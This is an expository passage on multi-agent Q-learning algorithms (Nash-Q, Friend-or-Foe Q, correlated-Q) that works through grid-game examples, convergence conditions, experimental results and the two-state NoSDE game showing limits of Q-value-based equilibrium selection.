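Both games use a 3-by-3 grid. Agent 1 starts in the bottom-left corner and agent 2 in the bottom-right corner. On each turn, both choose at the same time to move left, right, up or down. An agent earns 100 for reaching its goal and 0 for an ordinary move. If both agents try to enter the same non-goal square, they stay where they are and each loses 1. The game ends as soon as either agent reaches its goal, and if both arrive on the same turn, both get 100. The discount factor is 0.99.

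In game 1, each agent's goal is the corner diagonally opposite its start, so their paths cross. Both can reach their goals in four moves without colliding, which is worth $0.99^3 \times 100 = 97.0$ to each at the start. If they collide in the bottom middle square on the first turn, the value drops to $-1 + 0.99 \times 97.0 = 95.1$. They can avoid this in several ways, all worth 97.0 to both. The game therefore has many equilibria but only one equilibrium Q-function, meaning one set of correct Q-values.

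In game 2, both agents have the same goal, the middle square of the top row, three moves away. A barrier above each starting square blocks upward moves half the time. The reliable route runs through the bottom middle square, but the agents can't both enter it on the first turn.

Suppose agent 1 takes the middle square and agent 2 tries the barrier. Agent 1 arrives on the third turn, which is worth $0.99^2 \times 100 = 98.0$. Agent 2 gets through half the time and arrives on the same turn. Otherwise it arrives too late and gets nothing, so its expected value is 49.0. Neither agent can gain by changing its plan alone, so this is an equilibrium. Reversing the roles gives a second equilibrium, and in a third, both agents randomise.

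| Equilibrium of game 2 | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes the middle, agent 2 tries the barrier | 98.0 | 49.0 |
| Agent 2 takes the middle, agent 1 tries the barrier | 49.0 | 98.0 |
| Each heads for the middle with probability 0.97 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

In the third equilibrium, the agents collide about 16 times on average before one of them tries the barrier. Hu and Wellman count three equilibrium Q-functions in this game. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020), a later study of the same two games, counts two equilibria, apparently because it leaves out the randomised one.

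### Nash-Q step by step

A Nash-Q agent keeps a Q-table for every player, so in the grid games it has one for itself and one for the other agent. Each table has an entry for every joint action in every state.

1. The agent takes an action, then observes both agents' actions, both rewards and the next state $s'$.
2. It looks up the Q-values for $s'$ in both tables, which together form a stage game, and computes an equilibrium of that game.
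3. For each player $j$, it adds the reward to the discounted equilibrium payoff, which gives the target $r_j + 0.99\,\mathrm{Nash}_j(s')$.
4. It moves the entry for the observed joint action toward the target in each table.

For step 2, Hu and Wellman used the Lemke-Howson algorithm, which works through a sequence of candidate strategies in a two-player game until it reaches an equilibrium. It returns one equilibrium, which can depend on the starting point.

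Take the start of game 2, and suppose that the tables currently hold these values (the correct ones for the randomised equilibrium):

| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes up |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 47.9, 47.9 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| **Agent 1 goes up** | 49.0, 98.0 | 61.2, 61.2 |

All three equilibria exist in this stage game. Agent 1 goes right, agent 2 goes left, and they collide. Each gets a reward of −1, and the next state is the start again. If the algorithm selects the equilibrium in which agent 1 takes the middle, the targets for the collision entries are $-1 + 0.99 \times 98.0 = 96.0$ for agent 1 and $-1 + 0.99 \times 49.0 = 47.5$ for agent 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, agent 1's entry rises from 47.9 to 52.7, while agent 2's barely changes.

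After this one update, agent 1 does better by colliding (52.7) than by giving way (49.0). Going right is now its better action whatever agent 2 does, so the other two equilibria no longer exist. If the algorithm had selected the opposite equilibrium, the same collision would have locked in that one instead.

### How a small error switches the target

The counterexample near the start of the report showed a Nash value jumping in games with a single equilibrium. When a game has several equilibria, the jump also depends on the rule for selecting one. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a natural rule in its experiments, picking the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

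In the table above, both deterministic equilibria have a total of 147.0. Suppose that agent 1's estimate for going right while agent 2 goes up is 98.1 instead of 98.0. The rule then picks that equilibrium, and the start is worth 98.1 to agent 1. If the estimate is 97.9, the rule picks the other equilibrium and the start is worth 49.0, so a change of 0.2 in one entry changes the start's value to agent 1 by 49.1.

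Errors of this size are unavoidable early in learning. Agent 2's value of 49.0 is an average of outcomes worth 98 and 0, and after 100 tries the estimate is still typically off by about 5. An error that large can also remove an equilibrium, because giving way is worth only 1.1 more to agent 2 than colliding.

*Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* proves that tabular Nash-Q converges in games of limited length if the selection rule avoids such jumps. The values of the final turns settle first, then those of the turns before them. At each stage, the errors in the selected values must shrink to zero as the errors in the stage-game payoffs do. The highest-total rule fails this requirement at an exact tie like the one in game 2.

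Rawat warns that learning can diverge when agents back up different equilibria. In game 2, a mismatch can hurt the agents even if every table converges. Suppose each agent always selects the equilibrium in which it takes the middle square. Each agent's pair of tables then converges to a correct equilibrium Q-function, but the two agents learn different ones. Both head for the middle and collide on every turn, so each gets a discounted total of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$, although either could have got 49.0 by giving way.

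More experience wouldn't fix this. The collision entry's target uses the equilibrium payoff of the next state, whatever the other agent does there, so repeated collisions leave the table unchanged. The opposite mismatch is much less harmful. If each agent expects the other to take the middle, both try the barrier, and each earns 65.1 on average.

### The convergence theorem

Hu and Wellman's theorem assumes that the agents try every joint action in every state infinitely often, and that learning rates fall as ordinary Q-learning requires. It also restricts the stage games using two special kinds of equilibrium, which *Finite-sample Guarantees for Nash Q-learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2023) formally defines. Here $Q_i(\sigma)$ is agent $i$'s expected payoff when the agents play the strategies $\sigma$.

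A global optimum is a combination of strategies $\sigma^*$ that gives every agent its highest possible payoff:

$$Q_i(\sigma^*) \ge Q_i(\sigma)\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \sigma.$$

A saddle point is an equilibrium in which no agent loses if the others deviate:

$$Q_i(\sigma^*) \le Q_i(\sigma^*_i, \sigma_{-i})\quad\text{for every agent } i \text{ and every } \sigma_{-i}.$$

Nash-Q converges if every stage game during learning has a global optimum and the agents always update their Q-values using their payoffs at that optimum. It also converges if every stage game has a saddle point and the agents always use their payoffs at a saddle point.

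These conditions work because they make the Nash target equal to either the joint-max or the maximin target. At a global optimum, each agent's payoff is its joint-max value. At a saddle point, an agent's strategy guarantees its equilibrium payoff whatever the other agents do, so that payoff is its maximin value. Joint-max and maximin updates are contractions, and all equilibria of the same kind have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the agent picks. As Shoham and colleagues recount, Littman therefore recast Nash-Q as two algorithms, one for friends and one for foes.

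The requirement to use the right kind of equilibrium is still needed. The climbing game has a global optimum worth 11, but a solver that returned the equilibrium worth 7 would break the condition.

*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) applies the theorem to games among large groups whose members cooperate with one another. Its proof and its restrictions on the stage games are essentially the same as Hu and Wellman's.

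### Bowling's objection and the repair

The original 1998 version was more permissive: each stage game had to have a global optimum or a saddle point, but the kind could vary between stage games. Bowling showed in 2000 that this isn't enough to guarantee convergence. In his counterexample, the correct Q-values have a saddle point and the current estimates have a global optimum. Hu and Wellman had overlooked this combination in their proof.

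Bowling ruled it out by requiring the same kind of equilibrium in every stage game, both during learning and in the final table. The 2003 theorem contains the corresponding restriction.

Bowling didn't think this gave a real guarantee. A table that meets the condition may no longer meet it after the next update. The estimates must also have the same kind of equilibrium as the correct Q-values, which the agent hasn't learned yet. Shoham and colleagues call it "extremely unlikely" that a game will meet the condition throughout learning, and add that this is hard to check in advance. They found few natural examples apart from zero-sum and common-payoff games, where minimax-Q and joint max already work.

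Game 2 violates the condition even with correct Q-values. In the equilibrium where agent 1 takes the middle, agent 2 gets 49.0, but another joint action would give it 98.0, so the equilibrium isn't a global optimum. It isn't a saddle point either, because agent 1's payoff falls from 98.0 to 96.0 if agent 2 goes left and collides with it. In game 1, every equilibrium is a global optimum, but the Q-tables can still violate the condition during learning.

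### The 2003 experiments

Hu and Wellman found that stage games in both grid worlds violated the conditions during learning. Nash-Q still converged consistently in game 1, but sometimes failed to converge in game 2. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* cites a reported convergence rate of 79% for game 2. The conditions are therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

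The two results fit the calculations above. In game 1, switching between equilibria doesn't change the final values, because every equilibrium is worth 97.0 to both agents. In game 2, a switch can halve or double an agent's value. But the games also differ in other ways, such as the random barrier, so two games aren't enough to show that a unique Q-function makes learning reliable.

The 2020 study tested its own variant, Delayed Nash Q-learning, which converged to an equilibrium in both games every time. Delayed Q-learning, the single-agent method it is named after, collects a batch of samples before it updates an entry. This may explain the improvement, because averaging over a batch reduces the noise that can change which equilibrium is selected.

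Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning, which uses the own-action max target. They trained the agents and then examined the paths that the final policies produced. In both games, agents were more likely to follow a jointly optimal path with Nash-Q than with single-agent Q-learning. In game 2, a single-agent learner's table has the same entry for heading to the middle square whether that square is free or contested. When only one of the two agents used Nash-Q, both agents still did better than a pair of single-agent learners.

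It is encouraging that both agents benefit when only one uses Nash-Q, but the partner in that test was a learner trained in the same game, not an unfamiliar agent that might insist on the middle square. Hu and Wellman also built an online version of Nash-Q that balances exploration against using what it has already learned, and found that it performed better.

### What the Nash target presumes about other agents

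A Nash-Q agent has to observe the other agent's rewards. In game 2, it can't learn that both agents have the same goal square until it observes the other agent receive a reward of 100 there. If it recorded the wrong rewards, it would compute an equilibrium of a different game.

The Nash-Q target also assumes that the other agent will play its part in an equilibrium from the next state on. The agent observes all its partner's moves but uses them only to decide which entry to update. A partner that moved at random throughout training would produce the same kind of table as an expert, as long as both tried all the joint actions.

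The third assumption is that the agents all choose the same equilibrium. Shoham and colleagues point out that when there are several optimal equilibria, agents need an outside "oracle" to coordinate them. They ask why learning should be used for coordination if such an oracle exists. They also question why an equilibrium of each stage game should matter to agents playing one long game. A later section shows that some Markov games have equilibria that no agent can work out, even from the correct Q-values.

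Ozdaglar and colleagues conclude that most update rules of this type are better seen as ways to compute an equilibrium than as natural ways for self-interested agents to learn. Computing an equilibrium is useful for a designer who controls all the agents and can give them the same selection rule, but much less useful for an agent that has to deal with unfamiliar agents. Shoham and colleagues cite the Trading Agent Competition, in which programs written by different teams traded with one another without computing equilibria. The programs mostly predicted future prices and treated them as external events, even though their own trades could influence those prices.

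An agent may be able to learn an equilibrium with less information. Medhin, Papanicolaou and Zrida (2023), in *Partial-Information Q-Learning for General Two-Player Stochastic Games*, study a version in which neither player sees the other's actions or knows its strategy. They prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium of the full-information game in general two-player games with finitely many states and actions. The method also avoids computing an equilibrium at every step. Convergence may still be slow, since finding an equilibrium is hard even in a single stage game. The proof also assumes that both players use the algorithm, so it doesn't cover an opponent that learns in another way.

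### Backing up current policies instead

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) argues that the equilibrium computation in Nash-Q is unnecessary. An agent instead updates its Q-values using what the agents' current policies would earn in the next state. The agents also learn with help from an adviser, an existing method that recommends actions but may be wrong. In one motivating example, the learners fight wildfires and the adviser is a physics-based model of how fire spreads.

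Suppose each agent currently chooses evenly between its two actions at the start of game 2. The start is then worth the average of the four entries in its table, which is 64.0 for either agent. Raising one entry by 0.2 raises this value by only 0.05, compared with the jump of 49.1 under the highest-total rule. But the policies must change during learning. If they move toward an equilibrium and the selected equilibrium switches, the target will gradually move with them.

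The theoretical gain is smaller than it may seem, because the proof also relies on a global optimum or a saddle point. Replacing the equilibrium payoff saves a lot of computation at each update, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to games like game 2.

### Deep versions

Philippe Casgrain, Brian Ning and Sebastian Jaimungal published Nash-DQN in 2022, for games in which agents choose continuous quantities, such as how much of an asset to trade. Its neural networks estimate each agent's equilibrium action and the value of the state at that equilibrium. A quadratic formula then estimates how payoffs change when the agents deviate. The equilibrium value is already one of the outputs, so the algorithm doesn't need to solve a stage game. (The algorithm that Ding and colleagues tested on Atari games has the same name, but it does solve one.)

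*Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025) combines equilibrium computation with targets based on current policies. In its simulated computer network, a Red agent tries to break into machines and a Blue agent defends them. Red's reward is the negative of Blue's, so all equilibria of a stage game have the same value and the selection problem of game 2 can't arise.

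Training repeats three phases. The agents first play many copies of the simulation in parallel. A central network, which sees both agents' observations, then learns a Q-value for every joint action, using the target

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a_B,\,a_R} \pi_B(a_B)\,\pi_R(a_R)\,Q(s',a_B,a_R),$$

where $\pi_B$ and $\pi_R$ are the current policies in the next state. Finally, the algorithm computes an equilibrium of each stage game and trains each agent's policy to imitate its part. The policy network sees only its own agent's observations, so the agent can act without the central network after training.

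Xie and colleagues chose this target because equilibrium-based targets were likely to fluctuate early in training. The equilibrium therefore affects the Q-values only indirectly, through the policies. Until the policies match the computed equilibria, the central network estimates the current Blue agent's return against the current Red agent, not a security level.

In tests after 1,000 rounds of training, Blue faced B-line, a scripted attacker that heads aggressively for its target. Blue's average total reward over 1,000 time steps was about −5,660, with a standard deviation of about 4,350. Rewards are negative because they measure damage to the network. Over an episode, Blue came to rely mainly on restoring and analysing machines and almost stopped setting decoys.

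An episode also contained 107 successful "impacts" on average and 539 in the worst case. The paper takes the steady rise in this count as a sign that Blue is effective, but by the paper's own definition the count measures Red's successful attacks. It also concludes that its policies outperform a heuristic agent, but it gives no score for any other defender against the same attacker. And because B-line never adapts, the test can't show whether Blue would perform well against an opponent trained to exploit it. Robustness to such an opponent is the main reason to want an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game.

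## Three grid games: friend, foe and correlated targets compared

Nash-Q is guaranteed to converge only where its target coincides with joint max or maximin. In 2001, Littman proposed using those two targets directly, without computing an equilibrium. In 2003, Greenwald and Hall compared his algorithm with ordinary Q-learning and their own correlated-Q on three grid games, two from Hu and Wellman and one of their own. Some agents with correct value tables never finished a game, and in the third game the agents with the highest combined score were not playing an equilibrium.

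### Friend-or-Foe Q-learning

The designer tells a Friend-or-Foe agent in advance whether each other agent is a friend or a foe. With only friends, it uses the joint-max target (Friend-Q), and with only foes, the maximin target (Foe-Q). With some of each, it assumes that its friends work with it and its foes work together against it. If $x$ is a joint action of the agent and its friends, and $y$ a joint action of the foes, the value of the next state is

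$$V_i(s') = \max_{\pi}\,\min_{y}\,\sum_{x}\pi(x)\,Q_i(s',x,y).$$

Here $\pi$ assigns a probability to each joint action of the team. Suppose an agent and a friend each call heads or tails, and each earn 1 if their calls match and a foe guesses the opposite side. If they call heads together half the time and tails together the other half, they each earn 0.5 on average whatever the foe does. If each tosses its own coin, they average only 0.25, so the value in the formula may depend on coordination that the agents don't have.

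Friend-or-Foe Q-learning always converges if the agents keep trying every joint action and lower their learning rates suitably, because both of its updates are contractions. The values it learns need not belong to any equilibrium, but Littman showed that Friend-Q learns equilibrium values if the game has a coordination equilibrium (the global optimum of the Nash-Q theorem), and Foe-Q does so if the game has an adversarial equilibrium (the theorem's saddle point).

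Nash-Q's convergence proof requires every stage game encountered during learning to have a coordination equilibrium or an adversarial equilibrium. Friend-or-Foe converges without either, but needs one for its final values to be equilibrium values. Hu and Wellman's second grid world has neither, and Friend-Q values its start at 98.0 for both agents, although no equilibrium gives both of them that value.

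Whatever the game, Foe-Q's policy also guarantees the agent its security level. To see why, let $V$ be its finished values and $\pi$ its policy. The linear program that Bab and Brafman (2008), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Common Interest and Fixed Sum Stochastic Games*, set out for each state ensures that, for every action $a_{-i}$ of the others,

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi(a_i\mid s)\,\big[\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\,\big] \;\ge\; V(s),$$

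where $\mathbb{E}\,V(s')$ is the expected value of the next state. One turn of play followed by a payment of $V(s')$ is therefore worth at least $V(s)$. The same is true at the next state, so the payment can be put off for another turn, and then another. After $k$ turns it carries a factor of $\gamma^k$, which shrinks to zero. The rewards alone then average at least $V(s)$, whatever the opponent does.

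This floor is guaranteed only if the table is correct. If entries are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the agent may choose a mixture that guarantees up to $2\varepsilon$ less per turn, and the floor can drop by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of one point can lower the floor by 20 points.

### Correlated equilibrium

Greenwald and Hall's own target is based on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. For example, drivers at a traffic light follow a shared signal instead of choosing independently, and each driver does best to obey it as long as the others do.

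Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, which has the same shape as the bottleneck at the start of the report:

| | Other yields | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Agent pushes** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the two deterministic Nash equilibria, one agent gets 7 and the other 2. In the third, each agent yields with probability 2/3 and gets 4.67 on average.

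Suppose a mediator draws a joint action at random, choosing "both yield" with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes in which only one agent yields with probability 1/4. It tells each agent only its own action. An agent told to push knows that the other will yield, so it gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by yielding. An agent told to yield can infer that the other will also yield with probability 2/3, so obeying and pushing have the same expected payoff: $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 2 = \tfrac23 \times 7 \approx 4.67$. Neither agent gains by disobeying, and each averages 5.25, compared with 4.5 from a public coin toss between the two deterministic equilibria.

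The recommendations have to be private. If an agent told to yield knew that the other had also been told to yield, it would push and get 7 instead of 6.

In general, a correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over joint actions such that, for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ it might be told to take and every alternative $a'_i$,

$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi(a_{-i}\mid a_i)\,Q_i(s,a'_i,a_{-i}).$$

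A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the agents' actions are independent, so an agent learns nothing about the others from its own instruction. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the joint probabilities, so a linear program can find one much more easily than a general algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium.

Correlated-Q uses the agent's expected payoff in such an equilibrium as the value of the next state. Because a stage game can have infinitely many correlated equilibria, Greenwald and Hall tried four selection rules:

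| Rule | Equilibrium it selects | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Highest total payoff | 5.25 each |
| Egalitarian | Highest payoff for the worst-off agent | 5.25 each |
| Republican | Highest payoff for the best-off agent | 7 for one, 2 for the other |
| Libertarian | Each agent selects the one it likes best | Both push and get 0 |

### The third game and the scores

In the first of Hu and Wellman's games, the agents' paths to opposite corners cross. In the second, they share a goal, and the only reliable route to it starts in a square that just one of them can enter. Greenwald and Hall's third game is a version of Chicken played out over several moves on a grid. A game without collisions takes three moves, and a collision again leaves both agents where they are and costs each of them 1. The final scores fit these payoffs:

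| | Other gives way | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives way** | 120, 120 | 100, 125 |
| **Agent insists** | 125, 100 | Collision |

After training, each pair of agents played 10,000 moves, starting a new game whenever one ended. The table shows the two agents' average scores per game, with the number of finished games in brackets. If a pair finished no games, the table shows total scores instead of averages.

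| Algorithm | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100, 100 (2,500) | 49, 100 (3,333) | 100, 125 (3,333) |
| Foe-Q | 0, 0 (0) | 67, 68 (3,003) | 120, 120 (3,333) |
| Friend-Q | −10,000 each (0) | −10,000 each (0) | −10,000 each (0) |
| Utilitarian correlated-Q | 100, 100 (2,500) | 50, 100 (3,333) | 116, 116 (3,333) |
| Egalitarian correlated-Q | 100, 100 (2,500) | 51, 100 (3,333) | 117, 117 (3,333) |
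| Republican correlated-Q | 100, 100 (2,500) | 100, 49 (3,333) | 125, 100 (3,333) |
| Libertarian correlated-Q | 100, 100 (2,500) | 100, 51 (3,333) | −10,000 each (0) |

### Why Foe-Q hides in one game and does well in another

In the first game, the Foe-Q agents retreated to corners and stayed there. Foe-Q values each agent's actions as if the other agent will block its way. An agent loses 1 point if it runs into a blocker and none if it keeps clear, so the most it can guarantee itself is 0. Neither agent reached its goal, although they could easily have scored 100 each.

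In the second game, the scores are close to what we would expect if both agents always try their barriers, each of which lets an agent through half the time. Trying the barrier is the cautious choice because it averages about 50 points even if the other agent takes the middle square. When both agents try, both get through a quarter of the time, only one gets through half the time, and otherwise they try again. Each agent then scores in two thirds of the games, and a game lasts 3⅓ moves on average. We would therefore expect 66.7 points each and 3,000 games, very close to the 67 and 68 points and 3,003 games in the table.

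In the third game, an agent that gives way gets 120 if the other also gives way and 100 if the other insists. Insisting risks a collision, so both Foe-Q agents give way, and their total of 240 is the highest in the table. This is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 125 by insisting while the other gave way. The agents do well because each wrongly assumes the other is working against it, as with the two maximin robot arms that both lifted the pot.

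### Correct values and endless collisions

In the second and third games, Friend-Q agents collide for the same reason that joint-max learners do at the bottleneck. The first game is more surprising because it has a coordination equilibrium, so Littman's theorem applies and the agents learn the correct values.

At the start of that game, agent 1 can usefully go right or up, and agent 2 can go left or up. With Hu and Wellman's discount factor of 0.99, the values to each agent are:

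| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes up |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 95.1 | 97.0 |
| **Agent 1 goes up** | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each agent picks a joint action worth 97.0 and plays its own part in it. If agent 1 picks "right, up" and agent 2 picks "up, left", they play "right, left" and collide in the bottom middle square. They stay where they are. As with mismatched Nash-Q agents, repeated collisions leave the table unchanged, so they keep making the same choices.

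An agent that re-drew its choice among the three best joint actions on each turn would soon escape. Agent 1 would go right a third of the time and agent 2 would go left a third of the time, so they would collide on only one turn in nine. A score of −10,000 therefore suggests that the agents broke the tie in the same way every time. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Friend-Q is sure to reach a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a one-shot game only if there is exactly one. (An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no agent could do better without another doing worse.)

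These collisions depend on details of the setup. Bab and Brafman ran Friend-Q on a version of the first game in which both agents receive a single shared reward of 48 when both are at their goals. Their agents had no rule for breaking ties, yet they learned to reach the goals in all 100 trials, taking four moves in 62 trials and five in the rest. The learned values of the best joint actions were rarely equal, so there was seldom a tie to break. The agents also started with the same Q-values and saw the same rewards, so their tables were always identical and had the same best joint action. In the original game, each agent has its own rewards and table, and a tiny difference between the tables could send them into the same square.

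Adding a shared order for breaking ties didn't help. Agents with such an order learned a four-move route in only 49 of 100 trials. Bab and Brafman suggest that early failures to coordinate had served as useful exploration.

Exploration was a bigger obstacle in another of their games, where two agents have to move a heavy object together. Moving it to the nearer corner earns 27, and moving it to the farther one earns 80. Friend-Q with the shared tie-breaking order never learned to reach the farther corner in 100 trials of 30 million moves each. Once the agents knew how to reach the nearer corner, they could discover the farther one only if both happened to explore at the same time. When they explored together on a fixed schedule, they learned the better route in every trial. Their exploration faded too fast to meet the conditions of Friend-Q's convergence theorem, but a limited amount was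 enough because they explored together.

### Why ordinary Q-learning coordinated

Ordinary Q-learning matched the best correlated-Q agents in the first game and reached an equilibrium in the other two, even though its table has no entries for joint actions.

This is probably because the values in an own-action table come to reflect the partner's habits. If agent 2 starts taking the middle square in the second game, agent 1 keeps colliding when it tries the same, so its value for going there falls until the barrier has the higher value. The agents end up in different roles, and which of them gets the better one depends on chance. Friend-Q agents have the more accurate table but play far worse, because an agent can know the exact value of every joint action without knowing which action its partner will choose.

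This kind of adaptation isn't reliable, as Q-learning's weaker results in Hu and Wellman's tests and its swinging values in soccer show.

Flexibility also helps when partners use different algorithms. Bab and Brafman paired Friend-Q with OAL, which learns a model of the game and chooses actions partly from the partner's recent moves. With random movement errors in the first game, the pair earned 4.7 per move, compared with about 5 when both agents used the same algorithm. Mixed pairs that included R-max did much worse, because R-max relies on its partner to follow the same exploration plan. Bab and Brafman recommend R-max when one designer controls every agent in a shared-interest game, and Friend-Q when partners may coordinate in unknown ways.

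### Where the signal comes from

The utilitarian, egalitarian and republican versions of correlated-Q never failed to coordinate, but they relied on a central mechanism. It uses every agent's Q-values to compute one equilibrium, draws a joint action from it, and tells each agent which action to take. The agents therefore don't have to coordinate on their own, which Friend-Q's agents failed to do.

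In the libertarian version, which lacks this help, each agent computes the correlated equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it. In the third game, both agents held to their preferred equilibria and collided on all 10,000 moves. They coordinated in the second game, even though each would also prefer the middle square there. Perhaps learning had already removed one of the equilibria from the stage game at the start, as a single collision could do with Nash-Q.

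Shoham and colleagues describe correlated-Q as "throwing in the towel", since it assumes a coordinating device from the outset. They don't object to this assumption, but they see no reason to expect that the signal in a computed equilibrium will be available to the agents. They also note that the agents in Greenwald and Hall's early simulations seemed to end up in ordinary Nash equilibria, in which case they would need the signal only to choose among those equilibria.

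The scores in the first two games are consistent with that, but the utilitarian and egalitarian scores in the third are not. Those agents finished 3,333 games in 10,000 moves, so they never collided. If they had randomised independently, both would sometimes have insisted and collided. The averages fit the mediator's mixture from Chicken quite well. In that mixture, both agents give way half the time and each insists alone a quarter of the time, which gives an average of 116.25.

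A central mechanism does not make the values converge. In a 2005 version of the paper, Greenwald, Hall and Martin Zinkevich proved that some variants of correlated-Q converge, but only in zero-sum and common-interest games. They also computed the values for the first grid game directly from its rules instead of learning them. With the egalitarian rule, the computation settled into a cycle of policies, even though the egalitarian learners had each scored a perfect 100 in that game.

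Another way to avoid the selection problem is to change the kind of equilibrium. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) assumes that agents dislike risk and do not optimise perfectly. Under its conditions, the update has a single fixed point, the Q-values converge to it, and the stage-game policies form an equilibrium of the whole Markov game. The values therefore correspond to one joint policy, unlike Friend-Q's values in the first game, which fit many joint policies. But the payoffs are adjusted for risk, so the result is generally not a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

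Later research has also found ways to reach correlated equilibria without a mediator. *Regret Minimization and Convergence to Equilibria in General-sum Markov Games* (Erez, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent a learning rule that keeps its swap regret low. Swap regret is the most an agent could have gained by consistently replacing each of its actions with another. In a repeated matrix game, if every agent's swap regret is low, the record of their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium, because an agent would gain little by disobeying a mediator that recommended those same actions. The agents' adjustments to one another create the correlation without communication.

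*Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2025) presents a faster way to learn a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which an agent decides whether to obey its instruction before hearing it. After $T$ rounds, the error is on the order of $(\log T)/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for standard methods in matrix games. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01 after 10,000 rounds.

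Both results require all the agents to run the same algorithm. Erez and colleagues cite earlier proofs that keeping regret low in a Markov game against hostile opponents takes an impractical amount of data and computation. The agents also cannot choose which correlated equilibrium they approach, whereas a utilitarian or egalitarian mechanism can select one.

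## A two-state game that defeats every target

The Friend-Q agents that collided forever had correct tables, but several joint actions tied for best and the tables gave no way to break the tie. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) describes a game in which ties cause a more serious problem. Even a perfect Q-table doesn't contain enough information to find the game's only stationary equilibrium, although the players never move at the same time and each sees everything the other does.

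### Keep or send

The game has two states. Only Player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only Player 2 has one in state 2. The player with the choice can keep the turn or send it to the other player.

| State | Action | Reward to Player 1 | Reward to Player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Player 1 chooses) | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (Player 1 chooses) | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (Player 2 chooses) | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
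| 2 (Player 2 chooses) | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The discount factor is 3/4, so a reward of 1 on every turn is worth $1/(1-0.75) = 4$. Either player can secure 4 in its own state by always keeping.

Suppose first that each player always makes the same choice. In each of the four possible pairs of choices, one player would gain by changing. If Player 2 always keeps, Player 1 should send, because it then earns 3 per turn from the next turn on, which is worth $0.75 \times 12 = 9$. If Player 1 always sends, Player 2 should send too, because it then earns 3 per round trip, which is worth 5.14 in state 2. But if Player 2 always sends, Player 1 gets nothing by sending, so it should keep. And if Player 1 always keeps, Player 2 would never earn anything again after sending, so it should keep as well.

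Zinkevich and colleagues call such games NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty"), short for "no stationary deterministic equilibrium". In rock-paper-scissors, players randomise to hide a simultaneous move. A stationary equilibrium in this game also requires randomising, even though the players never move simultaneously.

### Deriving the equilibrium

A player is willing to randomise only if both of its actions give it the same value. Let $p$ be the probability that Player 1 sends, $q$ the probability that Player 2 sends, and $V_i(s)$ the value of state $s$ to Player $i$.

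Keeping is worth 4 to Player 1, so sending must also be worth 4. This means $0.75\,V_1(2) = 4$, or $V_1(2) = 16/3$. The value of state 2 to Player 1 depends on what Player 2 does there:

$$V_1(2) = (1-q)\big(3 + 0.75 \times \tfrac{16}{3}\big) + q\,(0.75 \times 4) = 7 - 4q, \qquad q = \tfrac{5}{12}.$$

By the same reasoning, state 1 must be worth 16/3 to Player 2:

$$V_2(1) = p\,(3 + 0.75 \times 4) + (1-p)\big(0.75 \times \tfrac{16}{3}\big) = 4 + 2p, \qquad p = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

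Player 1 therefore sends two thirds of the time, and Player 2 sends five times in twelve. Each probability makes the *other* player indifferent. The equilibrium Q-values are:

| State and action | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1, keep | 4 | 4 |
| State 1, send | 4 | 6 |
| State 2, keep | 7 | 4 |
| State 2, send | 3 | 4 |

Player 1's two entries in state 1 are equal, and so are Player 2's in state 2. Only one player has a choice in each stage game, so any probabilities form an equilibrium, and the table gives no reason to prefer 2/3 to 1/2 or 0.

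A selection rule doesn't help. Under the utilitarian rule, Player 1 sends (a total of 10 against 8) and Player 2 keeps (11 against 7). But if Player 1 always sends, Player 2 does better by sending too.

### Two games with one Q-table

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that for every NoSDE game, there is another with the same states, actions, transitions and equilibrium Q-values, but different rewards and a different equilibrium policy. So no method that uses only the Q-values can find the equilibrium policy in both games, whatever its tie-breaking rule.

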